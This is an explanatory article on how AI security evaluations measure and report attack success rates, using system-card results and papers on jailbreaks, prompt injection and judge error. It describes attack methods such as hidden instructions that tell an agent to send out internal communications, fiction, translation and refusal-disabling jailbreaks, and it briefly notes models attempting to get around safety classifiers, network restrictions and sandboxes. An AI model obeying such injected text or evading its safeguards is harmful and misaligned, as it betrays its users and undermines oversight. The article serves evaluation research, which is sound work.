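# Reporting standards for AI security evaluations: simulated results and general vulnerability rates

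## What is a security evaluation of an AI system?

A security evaluation of an AI system is a test in which people attack the system, or have a program attack it, and record how often the attacks make it do something it should not do. The system is usually built around a large language model, a program that produces text. Developers call the system an agent when they connect the model to other software so that it can also open web pages, edit files or send email. When they release a model, they report their tests in a document called a system card. Most of the security results in it are attack success rates, the share of attempts, goals or scenarios in which a test attack worked.

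The result of a security evaluation can depend heavily on the details of the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports a July 2026 result for the model as a browser agent, which works through web pages on a user's behalf. The testers prepared 129 scenarios, each with a malicious instruction somewhere on the pages, and made ten attempts at each. With a set of protections called auto mode switched on, no attempt succeeded in any scenario. With the added protections off and the model's extended reasoning on, at least one attempt succeeded in 11 of the same scenarios. Someone could quote the 0 to call the agent safe or the 11 to call it unsafe, but neither number is an estimate of how often attackers hijack Opus 5 in ordinary use.

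Newer figures are also available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, gives similar or better results on every prompt injection evaluation it includes, and the company released further models in November.

### The model and the deployment

A model is the trained network by itself. A deployment is the model plus whatever surrounds it in use: the system prompt (standing instructions from the company that runs the product), the tools the model can call, the permissions it holds, and safeguards such as classifiers that screen its inputs or block its actions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) also counts memory stores, monitoring and human operators as parts of the system, because the harm depends largely on the model's surroundings. The same text may do nothing in an isolated chatbot but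 a good deal of damage in an agent that can write to a database.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share a single underlying model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), but are sold as separate products. Fable is open to general users and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available directly only to vetted users. When the newer Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A tester who sends such requests to Fable 5.2 and scores the replies is therefore measuring a classifier and two models at once. Safeguards also change between releases. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, while maintaining that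 the protection was as robust as before.

A test result therefore applies to a particular configuration, which is everything the testers hold fixed: model version, reasoning setting, system prompt, tools, safeguards and product. Testers can use a configuration that isn't on sale. For example, the browser test ran inside Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that is always sold with at least one layer of protection, a set of probes that inspect incoming content. Anthropic removed the probes for the "without safeguards" runs to compare the bare model with its safest setup.

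### Attacks and attackers

A prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in content that an AI system reads while doing a task. Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise a newsletter. The newsletter contains a line, invisible to the user, telling the assistant to end its summary with the word "pineapple". If the summary ends with "pineapple", the injection has worked, because the assistant has treated a stranger's text as an order from its user. In Anthropic's more serious example for Opus 5, hidden text tells the agent to send out a company's recent internal communications.

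Natanzi and Tang also use "prompt injection" for instructions that a user types in directly, and they call the hidden kind indirect prompt injection. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls the hidden kind agent hijacking. In tests of agents, "prompt injection" nearly always means the hidden kind. Browser agents are especially exposed to it, and Anthropic gives two reasons. Any page, embedded document, advertisement or script may carry an instruction, and an agent that follows one can click buttons, fill in forms and download files.

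A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to produce something its safeguards should refuse. For example, a publisher might tell its chatbot never to reveal the endings of its detective novels, and a reader might get it to reveal one by repeatedly rephrasing the question. The user is the attacker here and the publisher is the victim, whereas the victim of a prompt injection is usually the user. The two kinds of attack overlap in practice, since a hidden instruction can also aim to make a model break its safety rules. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) draws finer distinctions in its taxonomy and glossary of attacks on machine-learning systems.

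Red teaming means looking for such weaknesses by attacking the system. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, defines it as "adversarial probing of AI systems to identify vulnerabilities" but excludes it from its scope, along with tests of agents. In a small red-teaming exercise, a company might pay three people to spend a week sending its email assistant newsletters designed to make it misbehave.

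Red teams can prepare their attacks in advance or develop them during the test. A static benchmark is a fixed collection of known attacks, the same for every system tested. For Opus 5, Anthropic used a benchmark of 1,130 attacks from a public competition. The security firm Gray Swan built the benchmark with government institutes and several developers. An adaptive attacker is a person or program that revises its attacks based on how the system responds, as the three people in the example would do if they read the assistant's Monday summaries before writing Tuesday's newsletters. Anthropic warns that fixed collections can give a false sense of security, since a model may resist every familiar attack pattern and still be vulnerable to a new one.

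### One test from start to finish

An imaginary email assistant summarises messages, drafts replies and can send mail. Its maker wants to know how well it resists prompt injection.

The testers begin by writing 50 scenarios. Each scenario has a task, a setting and an outcome that would count as a breach. In one, the user asks for a summary of the week's newsletters, and the breach is a message sent to an address outside the company. The choice of scenarios affects the result. Anthropic selected its browser scenarios so that the agent always encountered the attack. If the agent had sometimes finished its task without opening the page that contained the attack, those runs would have counted as failed attacks and lowered the attack success rate, even though the model had not resisted an attack.

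Next, the testers plant an attack. In a dummy mailbox, they add a hidden instruction to one newsletter for the assistant to send the lunch menu to an outside address that the testers own. An attempt is one run of one attack in one scenario, and the testers must decide how many attempts to allow per scenario. Anthropic allowed 10 in its browser test and 200 in its coding test.

Evaluators then run the agent. They keep the configuration fixed, reset the mailbox and type the ordinary request. A language model's behavior varies from run to run, so a single run per scenario could miss an attack that fails nine times but succeeds on the tenth.

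After each run, a judge decides whether the attack succeeded. The judge may be a person, a rule or another model. In the lunch menu example, a rule that checks the log for outgoing mail to the test address is enough. Anthropic's browser test likewise used a program that checked the state of the environment. Other cases are harder to judge. If the assistant drafts the message and then asks the user whether to send it, the rule records a failed attack, but a human reviewer might record a success because the assistant had begun to follow the attacker's instructions. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a stricter judge, one that flags borderline behaviour, produces a higher attack success rate for the same model.

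Finally, they count the successes. Suppose a test has 50 scenarios with ten attempts each, and six of the 500 attempts succeed, four in the newsletter scenario and one in each of two others. The attempt-level rate is the share of all attempts that succeeded, which is 6 of 500, or 1.2%. The scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, which is 3 of 50, or 6%. Both rates are correct, and "attack success rate" alone could mean either. The gap can be much wider in real tests. In Anthropic's coding test without safeguards, 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5 with extended reasoning succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios, or 32.5%.

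### Three kinds of statement

People draw three kinds of statement from tests like this one, and each needs different evidence.

An existence proof is a demonstration that an attack can work at least once, with no claim about how often. For the email assistant, an example is "A hidden instruction in a newsletter can make this assistant send a message to an outside address." One success is enough, provided that the testers can reproduce it and the judge seldom errs. Kaur expresses the strength of this evidence as a likelihood ratio. Let ε be the probability that the procedure reports a success that did not happen. Assuming that the procedure reliably reproduces real failures, a reproduced success is 1/ε times as probable if the assistant can fail in this way as it is if the assistant cannot. If ε is 1%, the ratio is 100. A run of failed attacks, however long, is almost no evidence that the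 assistant cannot fail in this way, because the tests would probably miss a sufficiently rare weakness.

The largest existence proof to date may be in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and they found at least one working attack against every model. All 13 could therefore be hijacked at the time, but CAISI stresses that they differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded.

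A test rate is a success rate measured in one controlled configuration against a chosen set of attacks. An example for the assistant is "In version 2.1, with the mail filter on, 6 of 500 attempts from our set of newsletter attacks succeeded, in 3 of 50 scenarios." To support this rate, the testers need the complete count, including failures, and a record of the configuration, the attacks, the number of tries and the judging rule. The record is part of the result because, in Kaur's account, an observed rate depends on the model, the procedure for eliciting failures, the scoring rule, the assumptions about the attacker and the sampling method, and changing any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same. This is also why Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, find that the evidence often doesn't support conclusions drawn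 from comparing such rates.

A population rate is how often a defined group of real deployments is compromised over a defined period or number of uses. For the assistant, an example would be "In March, attackers' emails made the assistant send an unauthorised message in 4 of the 20,000 accounts that used it." The log of 500 attempts can't support such a claim, because the testers put an attack into every mailbox and nobody has yet counted how many customers receive one or how skilled the attackers are. Measuring the rate would require data from all real accounts, or a random sample of them, over a stated period. It would also require a way to detect compromises that no user noticed, which is probably the hardest part.

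Developers sometimes publish figures with this kind of denominator. Anthropic monitored its internal traffic and found that Opus 5 and its earlier snapshots tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Some of the traffic came from evaluations, but most was actual use by an identifiable group. The figure covers the model's own conduct, not attacks by outsiders.

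Testers can also try to infer a population rate from a test rate. Kaur lists three conditions for this inference. The test needs enough trials to separate a real difference from chance. Its inputs have to represent what the system will receive in deployment. Success on the test also has to reflect robustness that carries over to attacks outside it. The maker of the email assistant could meet the first condition by running more trials. To meet the other two, it would have to know what its customers' mail looks like and what attackers have not yet tried.

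### Who runs the tests, and who reads them

Developers do most of this work. Anthropic, for example, ran the majority of its Opus 5 evaluations in-house. A developer can switch safeguards off and test the bare model, which outsiders usually cannot do without its help, but it is also evaluating its own product. Government institutes provide some outside scrutiny. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release, as did two other outside evaluators, METR and Frontier Design. Security firms supply tools, attacks and contests. Gray Swan hosted the competition that CAISI analysed, and Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs. University researchers, such as Natanzi and Tang at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, contribute surveys and classifications. These groups also work together. CAISI carried out its analysis with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several of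 the developers.

The press is usually the first to put the results into plain language. The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on the 0 of 129 result. VentureBeat based its headline about the earlier Opus 4.8 on the 31% rate before safeguards. Regulators read the same documents, and Kaur observes that they have begun to treat such evaluations as the main empirical basis for oversight decisions. Anthropic's compliance framework covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models.

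Buyers also read security evaluations. NIST names procurers among those who can use its work on the statistics of AI evaluation, and VentureBeat has presented published attack success rates as numbers that security leaders can use to make purchasing decisions. A buyer would presumably most like to have a population rate for a company like its own, but the system card reports a test rate for a configuration that may not be the one on sale.

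## What does an attack success rate estimate?

The email assistant's attempt-level rate of 1.2% describes one completed test. Readers usually infer more from such a rate, for example that the assistant would resist similar attacks about as well next month, or that it is safer than a rival product with a rate of 3%. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft explain when a rate supports such conclusions. They treat it as an estimate of an unknown quantity, much as a poll of 1,000 voters estimates the views of the whole electorate. They object that red-teaming studies often don't define that quantity.

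### The parallel with clinical trials

Chouldechova and colleagues compare a red-teaming study to a randomised trial. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new treatment were alive after three years, against 40% of those on the standard one. Reporting these figures makes a descriptive claim, which nobody would dispute. "The new treatment would also keep more patients alive outside the trial" is an inferential claim. It depends on whether the trial had enough patients and whether they resembled patients elsewhere. "The new treatment is better" is an evaluative claim. It depends on the inferential claim and on three-year survival being the right measure, which someone worried about side effects or cost might deny.

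Suppose a new jailbreak succeeded 65% of the time and an older one 40% of the time. Researchers tend to conclude from such numbers that the new jailbreak is more effective. If the numbers come instead from attacking two models in the same way, researchers tend to conclude that the model with the lower rate is safer. Both conclusions are evaluative claims and need the same kinds of support as the claim about the treatment.

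Chouldechova and colleagues found that some well-cited jailbreak studies make a mistake similar to comparing two-year survival under a new medical treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Patients have less time to die in two years, so the new treatment would look better even if it did nothing, and recruiting more patients would not correct this.

### Threat models

To define the unknown quantity, they use a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts. Each part has a practical stand-in during the test.

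| Part of the threat model | What it specifies | Stand-in during the test | Example for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success criteria | Which responses count as undesirable, as a perfectly informed expert would rule | The judge | The assistant sends a message that its user did not authorise |
| Distribution of goals | What attackers want, and how common each aim is | A finite set of requests or scenarios | Mostly stolen invoices, occasionally internal documents |
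| Attack conditions | What attackers know, can reach and can spend | The test procedure | The attacker can send one newsletter a week and never sees the assistant's replies |

Once the testers have settled all three parts, an attack on a randomly drawn goal has a definite probability of succeeding. Chouldechova and colleagues call this the attack success probability, α. The observed rate is an estimate of α.

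Comparing two observed rates makes sense if two conditions hold. The first, conceptual coherence, means that the two α's are worth comparing because a difference between them would be informative about safety or the strength of an attack. The second, measurement validity, means that each observed rate measures its own α accurately. Running more trials reduces the random error in a rate but helps with neither condition, because a precise rate can still measure the wrong thing. The paper's deliberately silly example is a test that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Everyone could apply that definition consistently, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

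Testing both systems with the same procedure doesn't guarantee a valid comparison either. If a developer has trained its newest model on the test questions, rerunning the old benchmark will overstate that model's performance. Different procedures can also give comparable results. A company that tests for toxic speech in Canada needs separate English and French tests, but both can use the same definition of toxic speech.

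The group's earlier paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), was more pessimistic, arguing that attack success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. The later paper allows comparisons that meet the two conditions, and it exempts red teaming that only aims at existence proofs.

### How repeated attempts change the rate

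The number of attempts is one of the attack conditions, and it can change α enormously. Suppose that a single attempt at some goal succeeds with probability p, and therefore fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent and p stays the same throughout, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% for 10 attempts, 60% for 90 and 98% for 392. The system is equally vulnerable to a single attempt in all three cases.

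Chouldechova and colleagues reanalysed a published comparison of two jailbreak methods. Huang and colleagues (2023) had tested both on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Their own method, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's text generation settings, had a success rate of 89%. An older method, which adds a computed string of characters to the request, had a success rate of 31%. Huang and colleagues concluded that their method was more effective. But they had sampled 8 responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while the older method got a single response per request. The 89% therefore roughly estimates how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 31% estimates how often a single response does. A fairer comparison would have given the older method 392 tries too. This was feasible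 because that method had produced a sequence of 500 strings for each request on the way to its final one.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment to see how much the extra tries had contributed, collecting 49 responses to each request under every setting. A single response succeeded about 20% of the time, almost regardless of the setting. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. The settings that Huang and colleagues said weakened the model were mostly making repeated tries more likely to include a success.

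This can happen because an average doesn't show how requests differ. Suppose 100 requests have an average success probability of 20%. If 20 of them always succeed and the other 80 never do, 20% will have succeeded at least once after 49 tries. If each has a 20% chance on every try, nearly all of them will have. Higher temperatures moved the real model some way from the first case toward the second. The success probability fell for many requests, but fewer stayed at zero.

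The formula is therefore unreliable when given an average rate. If every scenario in Anthropic's coding test of Opus 5 had shared the average attempt-level rate of 0.56%, 200 attempts would have produced a success in about 67% of scenarios, but Anthropic reported 32.5%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives a method for predicting the rate for many attempts from only a few. It assigns each request its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution, and fits the distribution's two parameters, a and b, to the few attempts available. Under this model the expected rate after N attempts is 1 − B(a, b + N)/B(a, b), where B is the beta function. With a = 0.1 and b = 9.9, for example, the average success probability is 1%, but the rate after 392 attempts is about 31%, compared with 98% if every request had a 1% success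 probability. The prediction's accuracy depends on how well the assumed distribution matches the real one, especially for requests on which no attempt has succeeded yet.

Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 requests from a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues (2024) and sent each one to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times without a jailbreak. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best method in the original comparison had reached 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%. A new jailbreak that reports its best result out of 50 tries should therefore have to beat sending the unmodified request 50 times. The 83% and the 88% aren't strictly comparable, though, because they come from different judges. The repeated requests also used a temperature of 2.0, far above the default of 0.8 in Ollama, a popular program for running open models.

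A later experiment suggests that the effect doesn't depend on such an extreme setting. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B at the default temperature. A judge that looked for specific and convincing answers found no successes when the model answered each request once, but found a success for 25 of the 50 requests when the model answered each one 100 times. The researchers' own informal reading of the answers gave about 42%. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that this model will keep refusing.

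Attack success rates for one try and for 100 tries are both legitimate, but they describe different threats, and the right one to use depends on the attacker. A reader who wants the ending of a detective novel can ask the publisher's chatbot repeatedly, so the publisher should care about the rate over many tries. An email assistant might read a given newsletter only once, so the rate for one try is more relevant to an attack hidden in the newsletter.

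Besides the attempt-level and scenario-level rates, testers can report the success rate of the best single jailbreak template. Suppose they combine each of ten requests with two templates. Template A works on four of the requests, and template B works on three others. The attempt-level rate is 35% (7 of 20), the share of requests that succeeded with at least one template is 70% (7 of 10), and the best single template's rate is 40% (4 of 10). Chouldechova and colleagues found that one study uses the label "Top-1" for the share of requests that succeeded at least once, while another uses it for the best single template's rate. They add that many papers don't define their rate clearly and that the published code often omits the calculation.

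A stricter rule counts a request as a success only if all K attempts succeed. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses this rule to measure how consistently an attack works. The probability is then p^K, which falls as K increases, instead of 1 − (1 − p)^K, which rises. An attack that works 90% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten tries, but it will succeed all ten times only about 35% of the time.

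The number of attempts allowed can even reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna-7B, another open model, Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that repeatedly rephrases the request with one that wraps it in a fictional story. The rephrasing attack ran five separate searches with up to 25 responses in total and succeeded on 64% of requests. The fiction attack got one response and succeeded on 32%. With at most five responses each, rephrasing fell to 16% and fiction rose to 66%. The researchers had also cut the rephrasing attack from five searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal, but neither experiment alone supports a confident ranking.

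### Whether the requests represent the goals

Even with equal numbers of tries, an attack success rate can be a poor estimate if the test requests don't represent what attackers want. Chu and colleagues, for example, used 160 requests that were each supposed to break a rule in the usage policies of large AI companies. With no jailbreak and a single response, the models answered between 31% and 52% of them, and in some categories 80% or more. These figures could mean the models were very unsafe.

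Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and concluded that many were harmless. One asked how the subscription model of adult websites works. They also checked the ten requests in the political activities category against OpenAI's policy at the time. Answering one would clearly have broken the policy, answering two clearly would not have, and the other seven were borderline. Several asked whether the model could do something forbidden but didn't ask it to do so. Requests like these can't support Chu and colleagues' conclusion that OpenAI's models were especially vulnerable in this category despite an explicit prohibition.

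The 83% from repeated asking needs the same caution, because it comes from the same 160 requests. Repetition rivals sophisticated jailbreaks on this test set, but that doesn't mean Llama 2 will give dangerous help with 83% of dangerous requests in general.

Attack success rates are also hard to compare between categories. If a model complies with 60% of requests about fraud and 30% of requests about weapons, it may be weaker on fraud, or the fraud requests may be milder. Test authors have no agreed way to make requests equally difficult across categories. The comparison would be meaningful if the requests in each category were a representative sample of what real users ask, but it would then describe how the model behaves in use rather than an inherent weakness.

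### How judge errors change the rate

A judge can miss a real success, and it can count a failure as a success. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If a share α of attempts really succeeds, the judge counts TPR × α correctly and adds FPR × (1 − α) by mistake. The expected rate is

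E(rate) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to show how two equally vulnerable systems can have different reported success rates. Attacks on systems A and B both succeed 50% of the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of the responses from each correctly. For system A, it counts 76% of the successful attacks and 16% of the failed ones as successes, so the reported rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46%. For system B, the figures are 90% and 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. A reader would conclude that A is considerably safer. The judge's overall accuracy is the same for both systems, so a reader would need its error rates on successful and failed attacks for each system to detect the mistake.

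False positives matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose that 0.2% of attempts succeed and the judge has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%. Of 10,000 attempts, 20 succeed, and the judge correctly flags 19 of them. It also counts about 100 of the 9,980 failures as successes. The reported rate is therefore about 1.2%, six times the true rate, and more than four in five of the reported successes are false. A rule that checks a log for outgoing mail will rarely make this kind of error, but a model that classifies text as harmful or harmless can easily make it.

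The same judge would understate a high rate, so that a true rate of 50% would appear as 48%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the true rate at which the error changes direction. In the notation used here, it is FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), or about 17% for this judge. The judge makes systems look more vulnerable than they are below that rate and less vulnerable above it. Judge errors thus tend to shrink the measured difference between weak and strong systems.

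If the testers know the judge's error rates, they can undo the bias by solving the formula for α:

α = (rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to judges that are language models. They estimate the judge's two error rates from a sample of responses labeled by people. They then calculate a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in those estimates as well as in the test.

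In the example, the correction turns the reported 1.2% back into 0.2%. But at such low rates, a small error in the estimated FPR can change the result substantially. If the estimate from the labelled sample had been 0.8% instead of 1%, the corrected rate would be 0.4%, twice the true rate. If it had been 1.2%, the corrected rate would be slightly below zero. In one of the paper's examples, with a much higher reported rate of 30% and a worse judge, about 200 labelled responses give an interval ten percentage points wide. To tell 0.2% from 0.4%, a tester would need far more labels or a judge that hardly ever produces false positives.

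*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to adjust the pass mark instead of the result. Someone who will accept a true rate of at most 0.2% would set the limit for this judge's reported rate at about 1.2%. The method still needs a good labelled sample, because it has to account for error in the estimated TPR and FPR.

Repeated attempts make a false positive more likely for each request. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes, that these mistakes are independent, and that a request counts as broken if any of 50 responses is judged a success. The formula for repeated attempts then applies to the judge's mistakes, and Nguyen and colleagues calculate that the test would report a success on 39.5% of requests even if no attack worked. Testers who have checked a judge only on single responses therefore don't know how well it will perform when one success in 50 is enough.

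*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes this happening with real judges. The researchers collected 6,642 human labels for the responses of four open models to several kinds of attack. One attack retries a request with small random changes, up to 10,000 times. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks according to the automated judge, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives.

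The paper's title refers to its finding that four widely used judges were right only slightly more often than chance. That finding covers only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, because the researchers had people label only those to save effort. The sample therefore contains few plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and the judges would presumably score much better on a model's full output. But flagged responses are the ones counted as successes in an attack success rate, so errors on them are still serious. Adding more judges did not reliably help, because on some kinds of request all the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

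### When judges disagree about the same attack

In the main part of their October 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open models, with 50 harmful requests for each model, and applied three judges to the responses. The simplest judge counts a response as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences. The third is a language model, Qwen3-30B, that scores whether a response refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

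The results differed most for attacks that translate the request into a language with little training data and translate the answer back. Across the 150 combinations of request and model, 144 attacks succeeded (96.0%) according to the phrase list, 94 (62.7%) according to the classifier and 4 (2.7%) according to Qwen3. The translation attacks were the strongest of the eight by the phrase list's results and the weakest by Qwen3's. On Vicuna, the researchers read the responses that the classifier's selection step had picked and found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal phrase, but it doesn't help anyone do harm.

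The classifier wasn't consistently more lenient than Qwen3. For the fiction attack, it counted no successes, while Qwen3 found a 37.3% success rate. A simple conversion between the judges' scales therefore wouldn't make their results agree.

The study is small, covering 50 requests and three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of which date from 2023. The researchers didn't repeat the full experiment, test any difference for statistical significance, or check Qwen3 against independent human labels. Qwen3 also helped construct some of the attacks it later judged. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap between 144 and 4, but the size of the gap for current commercial models can't be estimated from this study, so it is best read as a demonstration that the choice of judge can decide the result.

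It is also unclear whether any of the judges made a mistake. A list of refusal phrases measures how often the model fails to refuse, while Qwen3 was meant to measure how often the model gives useful harmful help. In the terms of Chouldechova and colleagues, the two judges may have applied different success criteria rather than measured the same one with error. If a paper uses "attack success rate" for both figures, readers can't tell whether they differ because of the criteria or because of measurement error.

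Papers often leave the criterion vague. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers from major AI and human-computer interaction venues in *What Counts as Attack Success?*. Only 5 developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left the matter to the judge. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked to write fake news produces an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it isn't true. This counts as a success under a phrase list, but may not for a human reader who asks whether the text could plausibly hurt anyone.

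Wan and colleagues then applied eight judges from these papers to identical responses. They ran each of two attacks on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, with 520 requests per model. For one of the attacks, the first author labelled all 1,040 responses by hand and found 48 successes, a rate of 4.6%. Each judge's error rates can be calculated from the published counts of misses and false alarms. The table shows five of the eight judges, with both models combined.

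| Judge | Successes recognised, of 48 | Failures counted as successes, of 992 | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 41 (85%) | 27 (2.7%) | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 (94%) | 20 (2.0%) | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 (56%) | 6 (0.6%) | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 (27%) | 45 (4.5%) | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o, yes/no answer with stated criteria | 39 (81%) | 8 (0.8%) | 4.5% |

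OpenAI Moderation missed nearly three quarters of the successes, but its false alarms offset them, so its rate in the last column is only one percentage point above the human rate. Llama Guard 3 recognised almost all of the successes, but its rate is further from the human rate. A reported rate can therefore be nearly right even when the judge misses most of the real successes, and such a judge may be far off on the next model.

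The judges' errors differed between the two models, as in the hypothetical example of systems A and B. According to the human labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, a difference that chance could easily explain. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, which makes Llama 3 look more robust. It missed 16 of the 26 successes on Llama 3 but only 5 of the 22 on Llama 2, and most of those it missed on Llama 3 were fake news, fake reviews and similar content. OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%, which makes Llama 3 look less robust. It flagged 34 harmless Llama 3 responses, 32 of which were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. OpenAI Moderation receives only the response, so it can flag a refusal that mentions a bomb. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only the OpenAI Moderation difference remained statistically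 significant, even though it came from the judge's errors.

The attack success rate also depends on the threshold for success. One GPT-4o judge rated responses for harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5, as some published papers do, gave 1.3%.

One person assigned the human labels, using a rule they wrote after a pilot round. For requests about weapons or hacking, the rule counts any cooperative answer with steps in it as a success, even if the steps would not work. For fake news, it counts only text that could plausibly cause harm. A different rule would have produced a different number of successes and changed the error rates in the table. Wan and colleagues therefore describe their labels as one explicit reference point, not as the truth.

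Large differences were much more consistent across judges than small ones. The second attack in the experiment disables a model's tendency to refuse by altering its internal activity. Under all eight judges, its success rate was 58 to 91 percentage points higher than the first attack's on both models. The ranking of the two models changed with the judge, but a reader can be fairly confident about which attack is stronger without knowing which judge is best.

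## How much does the result depend on the configuration tested?

A tester can keep the judge and the definition of success fixed and still get very different rates for the same model. Section 5.2 of Anthropic's Opus 5 system card gives four success rates for a single prompt injection attempt against the model with extended reasoning and no added safeguards: 0.2%, 0.54%, 0.56% and 3.70%. The differences came from the model's task, the software around it and the people or programs attacking it.

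The 0.2% figure comes from the static benchmark of 1,130 competition attacks across 28 scenarios. The other three figures come from tests with adaptive attackers, which Anthropic repeated with safeguards on.

| Test of Opus 5 | Size | Without safeguards, by attempt | Without safeguards, by scenario | Safeguard added | With safeguard, by attempt | With safeguard, by scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
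| Coding | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (32.5%) | Probes | 0.18% | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Computer use | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.54% | 1 of 14 (7.1%) | Probes | 0.25% | 1 of 14 (7.1%) |
| Browser use | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 3.70% | 11 of 129 (8.5%) | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The coding test used Shade, an automated red-teaming tool from Gray Swan that searches for attacks, learns from the ones that work and draws on ideas from people. Shade had trained on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models but had not tuned its attacks to Opus 5. In the computer-use test, where the agent operates a graphical interface, Shade optimised its attacks directly on the 14 test cases. In the browser test, professional red-teamers supplied the attacks, and Anthropic kept the 129 environments out of the model's training.

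Anthropic describes this threat model as deliberately permissive. Its attackers know the scenarios and get many tries, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's details and is more likely to be detected with each further attempt.

### Attempts and scenarios

Opus 5 looks equally vulnerable in coding and computer use when measured by attempt, but more than four times as vulnerable in coding when measured by scenario. Both comparisons are correct, and they differ because of the number of successes behind each percentage.

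In computer use, the attack succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15 times. All of these successes were in one scenario, where the success rate was 7.5% (15 of 200). The attack failed in all 2,600 attempts across the other 13 scenarios, so no scenario had a success rate close to 0.54%. The testers would have reported 0% if they had left that one scenario out, and about 1.4% if they had added two more like it.

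In the coding scenarios, 0.56% of 8,000 attempts succeeded. That is about 45 successes, spread over 13 of the 40 scenarios. If all 40 had been equally vulnerable, the successes would have been spread over about 27, and the difference is too large to be chance.

The shortfall must come from differences between scenarios, or from tries that tend to succeed or fail together, perhaps because they use nearly the same text. Differences in how well Shade's attacks work within the same scenario would have the opposite effect, because they make a break more likely for a given average success probability. Suppose an attacker gets two tries with an average success probability of 50%. If each try independently has a 50% chance, at least one succeeds 75% of the time, but if one always works and the other never does, the attacker always gets through.

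The simplest explanation of the results is that about a third of the coding scenarios are somewhat vulnerable and the rest hardly at all. Attacks succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios, where 1.7% of attempts worked on average. None of the 5,400 attempts in the other 27 succeeded. The overall rate of 0.56% is therefore about a third of what a company should expect if its coding agent resembles one of the 13, and too high if its agent resembles one of the 27. A description of the 13 scenarios would tell either company more than a more precise average, but Anthropic doesn't identify them in the card.

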